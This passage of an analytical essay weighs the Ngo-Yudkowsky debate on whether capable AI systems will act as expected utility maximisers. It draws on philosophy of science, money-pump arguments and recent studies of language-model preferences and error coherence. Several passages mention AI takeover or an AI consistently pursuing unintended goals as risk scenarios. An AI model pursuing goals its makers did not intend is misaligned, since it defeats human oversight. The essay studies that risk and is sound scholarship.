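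But the figure of 0.9 assumes that somebody derived *F* strictly from *T*. Perhaps the theorist knew the answer and let it bias the derivation, and *T* gives *F* a probability of only 0.3, the same as its rivals. If the observer thinks there is an even chance of this, P(*F* | *T*) is the average of 0.9 and 0.3, which is 0.6. The probability of *T* is then 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.225), or 40%.

If the theorist had stated the prediction before anyone knew whether *F* was true, she could not have fitted her derivation to the known answer. The observer could then assign a probability of 50%, though in practice some doubt would remain because she might still have made an honest mistake. The observer could also reach 50% by checking the derivation, and then it wouldn't matter when she had made it.

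Yudkowsky is therefore right that known facts count. Even if the derivation has a 50% chance of being loose, the fact raises the theory's probability from 25% to 40%. Ngo is right that the same fact should move some people less than others, and that people who can't check the derivation can reasonably discount it. Someone who was sure the derivation was loose should stay at 25%.

The probability that rival theories give a fact matters at least as much as the timing of the prediction. For example, Yudkowsky predicts that people want things and act to get them, but someone who thinks people mostly follow habits and rules of thumb would expect to see nearly the same. If the rivals give the fact a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.3, even a strict derivation raises the theory's probability only from 25% to about 27%. Yudkowsky's example from evolutionary psychology is much better evidence for its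 theory than this prediction is for his.

Facts that everyone already knows also raise a technical difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of old evidence. Once an observer is certain of *F*, its probability is 1 whichever theory is true, so the formula leaves *T* at 25%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Colin Howson proposed solving this in 1984 by using the probabilities the observer would have had without knowing *F*. Yudkowsky was doing this informally when he imagined organisms that like rolling down hills. But people making such estimates already know *F*, and hindsight can distort their guesses about what they would otherwise have expected.

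### Facts that went into building a theory

Philosophers have argued about this since long before expected utility theory existed. Predictivism is the view that a theory gains more support from facts it predicted than from facts it explained afterwards. In *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, Maher (1988) lists Leibniz, Huygens and Peirce among predictivism's supporters, and Mill and Keynes among those who rejected it. Mill thought successful predictions were good for impressing "the ignorant vulgar". Keynes thought predictions impress people because those who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for believing it, and that this reason deserves the credit.

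Most of the recent argument concerns a weaker claim, that a successful prediction is a sign of some other merit. In the calculation above, for example, the prediction mattered only as a sign that the derivation was strict. The philosopher Roger White has called this weaker claim uncontroversial.

Patrick Maher illustrated the appeal of predictivism with two people who each forecast 100 coin tosses. One sees the first 99 results, repeats them and adds that the last toss will be heads. The other calls all 100 in advance and gets the first 99 right. Almost everyone would trust the second person more about the last toss, because guessing 99 tosses correctly by luck is so improbable that this person must have a reliable method.

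Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 results alternate between heads and tails. Both people will then forecast tails for the last toss, and there is little reason to trust either more than the other. Anyone can see the pattern, so it hardly matters who saw it first. This helps Yudkowsky if the coherence he found in human behaviour is as simple and visible as he believed, but Ngo complained that he couldn't see it.

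John Worrall (2014), in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, argues that what matters is whether the theorist needed the fact to fill in part of the theory, not whether the theory or the evidence came first. For example, the theory that light is a wave doesn't by itself give the wavelength of sodium light. A physicist can shine the light through two slits and calculate the wavelength from the pattern of bright and dark bands. Those bands then support a wave theory with that particular wavelength only if there is already independent reason to think that light is a wave.

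By contrast, the planets' occasional backward motion across the sky supports Copernicus, even though astronomers had known about it since antiquity. This motion follows directly from the idea that the Earth is moving and sometimes passes other planets. Ptolemy's followers, who put the Earth at the centre, had to add extra circles to the planets' paths and adjust the circles to fit the observations.

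Worrall's test might also apply to expected utility theory, though he was not discussing it. An agent's utilities are like the wavelength, because the theory doesn't supply them. If an observer explains why someone turned money down by giving her a high utility for honour, her refusal is evidence about her utilities but hardly supports the theory. An observation would support the theory much better if it followed from the theory whatever her utilities were. For instance, the theory implies that she won't prefer tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea.

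A related danger is overfitting, which means making a theory so flexible that it follows the accidents in the data as well as the real pattern. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that fitting a theory to known data is a bad method only when it fails to guard against this. One guard is a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

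score = log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − *k*

Here *k* is how many adjustable numbers the model has. A model with two of them and a log probability of −50 scores −52. A model with ten might fit the data better, at −45, but it would score −55 and would probably predict new data less well.

Hitchcock and Sober imagine Penny Predictor, who builds her theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, and Annie Accommodator, who builds hers from all of it. If an observer can calculate both theories' scores, it makes no difference who predicted what. Penny's success becomes useful when the observer doesn't know what the theories are or how the women arrived at them. Ngo was in something like this position. He knew the equations of expected utility theory but not how Yudkowsky got from them to claims about minds, and nobody could count the adjustable parts in that reasoning.

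### What physicists made of light bending

Ngo called falsifiable predictions "approximately the only reliable way" to avoid overrating a theory. Physicists don't seem to have given predictions that status in the most famous case, general relativity. The theory implies that starlight passing close to the sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, about twice what Newton's theory suggests. Arthur Eddington and his colleagues measured the bending during the eclipse of 1919, and Einstein became world famous.

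*Why was Relativity Accepted?* (Brush, 1999) summarised Brush's research on how physicists weighed light bending against Mercury's orbit, which Einstein had explained after the fact. Brush, who had published a study of the question in 1989, found that over the next couple of decades experts came to regard Mercury as the stronger evidence, partly because astronomers had measured its orbit more accurately and partly because the calculation drew on a deeper part of the theory. In the technical literature he examined from after 1923, only one physicist, Richard Tolman, explicitly gave light bending extra credit for being a new prediction. Brush also knew that the astronomer Donald Menzel had said something similar in 1929.

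Brush argued that an old anomaly can be safer evidence than a new prediction. Theorists had spent decades trying to explain Mercury's orbit with Newton's theory and had succeeded only by making implausible assumptions. Nobody had made a comparable effort to explain light bending, so a rival explanation might still turn up. It took about ten years before Einstein's supporters could plausibly say that no other theory accounted for the measurements. In terms of the calculation above, physicists had a much better idea of how probable Mercury's orbit was on the rival theories than of how probable light bending was.

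A prediction can also influence the people who test it. The physicist Steven Weinberg, quoted in Mayo's *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence* (1996), points out that Einstein didn't know the result when he developed his theory, but the astronomers knew his prediction when they made their measurements. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) argues that facts explained afterwards have an advantage of their own, because nobody can have manipulated the data to suit a theory that came later.

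According to *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014), Mercury seems to have mattered less than light bending in the early debates. That fits Brush's view that the eclipse forced physicists to take the theory seriously. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) disagrees with Brush and discounts Mercury as a test of the theory. Einstein did have Mercury in mind while he was still looking for the theory. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated the effect from an earlier version and got 18 arcseconds a century instead of 43. But the final theory left him no number to adjust, so Mercury still passes Worrall's test.

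Predictions may have counted for more in chemistry. Brush concluded that they helped persuade chemists to accept Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table, which had gaps for undiscovered elements. Worrall and the philosopher of chemistry Eric Scerri dispute this.

If Brush is right about relativity, Ngo overstated his first argument, but his second is largely unaffected, because Einstein had published his equations and any trained physicist could work out Mercury's orbit from them. Ngo wanted predictions because Yudkowsky had given him nothing similar to work from.

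### What outsiders should believe

dxu suspected that the real disagreement was over "modest epistemology", roughly the view that people should distrust their own reasoning when others don't share their conclusions. Yudkowsky had long opposed it, and he kept treating Ngo's questions as demands for a show of humility. Ngo said he was defending rigour, which would be valuable even to the only person in the world. adamShimi thought Yudkowsky had misread him. On this reading, Ngo was asking what ways of thinking Yudkowsky was using and why he expected them to lead to the truth.

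adamShimi urged Yudkowsky to write the essays that would explain this. Ngo, perhaps surprisingly, doubted that they would help much. He pointed out that the philosophy of science had done very little to improve science, and he thought people would learn more if Yudkowsky corrected their specific mistakes.

The commenter Lukas Gloor suggested testing this kind of theory by looking for counterexamples rather than asking for successful predictions. The view that advanced AI is the next stage of capitalism, for example, has obvious counterexamples, such as an AI that kills everyone or one that takes over and ends all competition. When a theory does fit, each apparent counterexample turns out to be an unusual instance of it.

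Ngo didn't see how this would work. Someone who believed in the link with capitalism could say that an AI killing everyone was what to expect from an increasingly destructive system. He noted that Marx had already said capitalism contains the seeds of its own destruction. He asked how anyone could tell a counterexample from an unusual instance.

"You know it when you see it," Gloor replied. He admitted that a crackpot would say the same. But he thought that people with a good record of reasoning, who feel they understand a mechanism that others don't, should trust their intuitions and assume they are not crackpots. If they are crackpots, he reasoned, they won't have much impact anyway. He added that people often have to find the right hypothesis before it has made any successful predictions, so there must be some skill in guessing well without them. Although his argument supported Yudkowsky,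 Gloor remained a bit sceptical of Yudkowsky's overall picture of AI.

He gave two examples of a good record, one like Yudkowsky's and a history of "highly upvoted posts in our communities". Upvotes show that readers found someone persuasive, which is poor evidence that the person was right.

Ngo said that Yudkowsky should certainly trust his own intuitions. He was asking what outside observers should believe if they didn't have time to absorb and evaluate those intuitions, and he didn't think that asking a theory's author for evidence that his intuitions match reality was modest epistemology. The calculation supports his view, because an author who has derived a fact strictly can be 50% confident in the theory while an outsider is 40% confident, without either having reasoned badly.

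But Ngo conceded more than he needed to. He had begun by warning about traps that theorists themselves fall into, and a theorist in such a trap will feel just as sure that the derivation was strict. Kepler still believed in the solids when he published a new edition of his book in 1621, after he had discovered that the planets move in ellipses.

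## Whether people, organisms and AI systems fit expected utility theory

Yudkowsky wanted Ngo to ask how anyone knows that a real thing comes close to the mathematics, so it is fair to ask this about expected utility theory. The mathematics is not in dispute. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a proof that an agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility if, and only if, its preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms. A lottery is an option that gives each possible outcome with a stated probability.

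- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** mixing the same chance of a third option into two lotteries doesn't change which one the agent prefers. Someone who prefers tea to coffee must also prefer a coin toss between tea and cocoa to a coin toss between coffee and cocoa.
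- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when the chance of X is high enough, but not when it is too low.

The courier choosing between two roads satisfies continuity. She takes the mountain road only when its chance of getting her there early is above 70%. An observer who knew only her choices could assign 10 to arriving early and 0 to never arriving, and her switching point would then put arriving late at 7. The theorem guarantees that numbers like these will fit all her choices if she satisfies the axioms, but whether she does is an empirical question.

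### What a money pump shows

The usual reason for expecting capable agents to satisfy the axioms is that they would otherwise lose money. Suppose the person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea pays 1 unit for each swap. Starting with tea, she pays for cocoa, then coffee, then tea again, and ends up 3 units poorer. The argument is that developers and competition will weed out AI systems that can be cheated like this, so advanced AI will maximise expected utility.

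Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, found several gaps in this argument. One is that nobody has a money pump for continuity. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid any risk of a disaster, however tiny. This may be unwise, but the agent gets something for its penny, so it isn't certain to lose.

Bales also doubted that competition removes every weakness of this kind. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company's board. Alice prefers Z to X to Y, Bob prefers X to Y to Z, and Carol prefers Y to Z to X. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies face ruthless competition, yet many boards still vote this way, presumably because hardly anyone can exploit them. A swindler would need to know the board's preferences and control the things it wants, and he could cheat even a perfectly consistent board by lying to it. People violate the axioms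 in various ways, while many other animals come close to satisfying them, so greater intelligence has not obviously brought greater consistency.

A weaker claim survives, which is that AI systems will come under some pressure to approximate expected utility maximisers, especially where others are likely to exploit them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) had reached much the same conclusion. This claim may be enough for Yudkowsky, who expected only a rough fit, but it leaves open how rough the fit would be.

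Completeness is a bigger problem. AI safety researchers had often claimed that theorems show any agent risks choosing something worse by its own standards unless it maximises expected utility. Thornley (2023) objected to this claim in *There are no coherence theorems*. None of the theorems the researchers cited has that conclusion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve exploitation, and the complete class theorem assumes complete preferences.

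Suppose someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still can't choose, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and she violates completeness. A trader might persuade her to swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, which would cost her a dollar. But her preferences don't force her to accept both trades. She can refuse to take anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Thornley argues that this policy protects her from every money pump for completeness without making her act against her preferences, as long as she knows what trades are coming and her strict preferences are transitive.

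Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied with a small theorem. If an agent puts a price on moving from any situation to any other, and nobody can pump money out of it, its preferences don't run in a circle. Shah noted that such an agent has complete preferences by assumption. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that avoiding circular preferences is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. They agreed on most of the substance. Shah thought critics had already made the objection in other words, and that anyone arguing that AI is dangerous has to argue separately that it will pursue goals.

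John Wentworth, who commented on the Ngo–Yudkowsky log as johnswentworth, once thought that agents could have preferential gaps without being worse off for it, but Soares changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and a co-author imagine sharing a pizza where each can veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy and the other vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom. They would do better if they agreed in advance that each will waive his veto with a certain probability. With the right probabilities, they end up with anchovy as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less. By making such deals, the pair comes to act like a single agent with complete preferences.

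The argument is a sketch, and it assumes that both parties expect the same offers and stick to the deal. If it works, agents have a reason to close their preferential gaps when they can. Thornley's policy would still let them keep the gaps without being money-pumped.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Even if someone proved that advanced AI will maximise expected utility, we might not be able to infer anything from that about what it will do. The tea drinker who paid 3 units to get her tea back may have wanted cocoa at nine o'clock, coffee at ten and tea at eleven. If the time is part of the outcome, her preferences aren't circular and the 3 units bought her what she wanted. Bales gives a similar example and a general method, which assigns a utility of 1 to whatever the agent actually does and 0 to everything else, so that even a robot that only twitches is maximising expected utility.

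The remedy is to limit what can count as an outcome or a utility. Bales thinks researchers might do this by studying present AI systems, or by arguing that advanced ones will have fairly simple goals. But the original argument was attractive because it seemed to predict the behaviour of advanced AI systems without requiring much knowledge of them.

The objection applies only if someone defines the outcomes after seeing the behaviour. If an experimenter lists the outcomes first and then asks an agent to choose between them, the agent may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which would contradict the theory.

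### Bacteria and game-playing programs

Wentworth tried to give Ngo a prediction of this sort. Bacteria can often turn one chemical, A, into another, B, and back again. Suppose that making B uses up a unit of the cell's energy and that turning it back recovers none. A cell that ran both reactions at once would be like the tea drinker, burning energy to end up where it started. Wentworth predicted that at any given time a biologist could assign a value *v* to every such chemical, so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. If the cell ran both reactions, the values would have to satisfy

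*v*(A) + *v*(energy) ≤ *v*(B) and *v*(B) ≤ *v*(A)

which is impossible if energy is worth anything.

Probability becomes relevant when an organism stores a resource for later, such as fat. The value of the store should then be a weighted sum of its values in the environments the organism might face, and the weights should be consistent across resources.

Wentworth had seen no experimental results on either prediction. He said that if a cell seemed to waste energy, biologists would probably find that it was doing something useful they hadn't understood. This sounded to adamShimi as though the theory would survive a failed prediction. Wentworth answered that a failure would count heavily against the theory if biologists investigated the anomaly and found nothing new.

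That is a fair answer in principle, but it depends on how strictly biologists judge a proposed use. They have known for decades about "futile cycles", in which cells run opposing reactions at the same time and burn energy. Some of these cycles may produce heat or let a cell respond faster, and Wentworth had allowed for exceptions that speed up a response. But an ingenious biologist can suggest a use for almost anything, so each suggestion must be tested separately, just as astronomers had to look for Vulcan.

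Another commenter proposed counting reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Much of the field relies on the Bellman equation, a simple version of which is

V(*s*) = max over *a* of [ R(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) V(*s′*) ]

Here V(*s*) is the value of being in situation *s*, R(*s*, *a*) is the immediate reward for taking action *a* there, and *s′* is the situation that comes next. If a move earns nothing now but has a 90% chance of leading to a position worth 10, and otherwise leads to one worth nothing, the current position is worth at least 9. A program can start with random values, adjust them until they fit the equation, and then use them to choose the best moves. DeepMind used a method of this kind to play Atari games.

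The commenter thought this was as good an example for expected utility as the central limit theorem had been for probability. It shows that expected utility is useful to engineers. But the engineers put the equation into the program, so its success is weak evidence about what happens when nobody puts it there.

### Yudkowsky's prediction about neural networks

When Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about successful predictions in September 2021, Yudkowsky made one about whether AI systems would fit expected utility theory. He predicted that if developers trained an AI that is otherwise "a large blob of layers" until it started solving many novel problems, it would learn to assign weights to aspects of outcomes and to possible paths through time. It would then, "by default, usually, roughly", multiply these weights to divide limited resources between conflicting plans. Language models now solve many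 novel problems, so researchers can begin to check this prediction.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of them to 23 language models and asked each model which it would prefer, repeating the questions with the options in both orders. They then fitted a utility to every outcome, treating it as a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, so that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

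P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If two outcomes have means 1 apart and spreads of 1, for example, the model should choose the better one about 76% of the time.

The more capable models were more consistent. If a model chose by tossing coins, its preferences among any three outcomes would form a circle 25% of the time, but for the largest models the figure was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also asked about lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. As models grew, the utilities they fitted to lotteries came closer to the average utility of the prizes. They found the same trend when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average utility of the possible candidates winning.

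These results favour Yudkowsky, and they came after his prediction. They also show more than that people want things, since a model could easily have ranked the outcomes consistently without treating lotteries as expected utility theory predicts.

But other results in the same work are less favourable. When Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. The team also offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. The more capable the model, the better its answers fitted hyperbolic discounting, a pattern also common in people. In a simple version, a sum due in *t* months is worth its amount divided by 1 + *t*. Such an agent prefers $100 now to $150 next month, which is worth $75 to it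 now. But it prefers $150 in thirteen months to $100 in twelve, since these are worth about $10.70 and $7.70. A year later it will want to reverse that choice, and a trader could charge it for both the choice and the reversal. Mazeika and colleagues took the finding as a sign that models care about the distant future, but it also suggests that their preferences are inconsistent over time.

The test of completeness was also weak. The instructions allowed only the answers "A" and "B", so no answer could indicate a preferential gap. *Utility Engineering* treats a model's growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but Thornley's dollar would be a better test. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes a design that at least counts answers such as "incomparable" as violations.

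*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) has since tested the idea that a model has a single ranking and that its inconsistencies are random noise. If so, a model that picks *x* over *y* 80% of the time and *y* over *z* 70% of the time should pick *x* over *z* at least 80% of the time. The models' choices broke this rule more than chance could explain in nearly all the cases tested, and several rankings predicted the choices better than one.

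This is a serious problem for the simplest picture, but it doesn't quite refute *Utility Engineering*. The rule follows only if the noise is the same for every option, and Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own spread. Suppose *x*, *y* and *z* have means of 2, 1 and 0, and spreads of 10, 0.1 and 0.1. Then a model would choose *y* over *z* almost always and *x* over *y* 54% of the time, but *x* over *z* only 58% of the time. It would break the rule despite having a single set of utilities.

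A weak link between models' consistent answers and their actions would be more damaging to Yudkowsky. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. On average, the utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. The paper then used the rankings in behavioural experiments and reported a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour. This kind of experiment tests Yudkowsky's prediction more directly than a questionnaire does, because he predicted how an AI divides its resources between plans.

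The consistent answers might instead come from the models' training data. Language models learn from human writing, and most people who write about parrots and elections have fairly stable opinions. A model that had learned to reproduce those opinions might look consistent without using them to pursue any goal. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that shared training data may be why the utilities of larger models resemble one another. They also found that they could read utilities off a model's internal activity, more accurately in larger models, but information can be present in a network without affecting its choices.

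### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied what happens when models go wrong. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety, usually at least 30 times each. They then divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

The team measures incoherence as the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. If the right answer is C, a model that always answers B has only bias, while a model that gives a different answer each time has a lot of variance.

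Errors became more incoherent the longer models reasoned or the more actions they took. Harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held when comparing attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The team also trained models of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. With increasing model size, bias shrank faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

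That would count against Yudkowsky's forecast, but the measure can be misleading. Suppose bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance falls from 2 to 1. Incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, even though the model has become more consistent and more accurate. An inconsistent answer to a science question is also different from an inconsistent preference, since an agent can be sure what it wants but unsure how to get it.

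Hägele and colleagues also reduced the inconsistency by averaging a model's answers over several attempts, which cut the variance in proportion to the number of attempts. They expect other kinds of error correction to help too, although an AI acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again. They chose tasks with clear right answers, where they believed training had aimed at the right thing. They worry that if developers train for the wrong thing, bias would come to dominate as models improve. Yudkowsky was most afraid of a capable system consistently pursuing something its makers didn't intend, and these experiments don't rule that out.

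Overall, Yudkowsky's prediction has done better than Ngo might have expected in 2021. Capable models rank outcomes fairly consistently, and they value lotteries in roughly the way he described. There is much less evidence that they use these values to choose between plans.

### Mathematics

Ngo and Yudkowsky also discussed AI's prospects in mathematics, in a conversation that MIRI published in February 2022. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and AI has advanced much further in mathematics since.

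This progress does little to show whether Ngo or Yudkowsky is right, because both had expected mathematics to need shallower thought than science. Deep scientific discoveries by AI systems would be a better test, particularly if researchers could tell whether those systems weighed outcomes and probabilities as Yudkowsky predicted.
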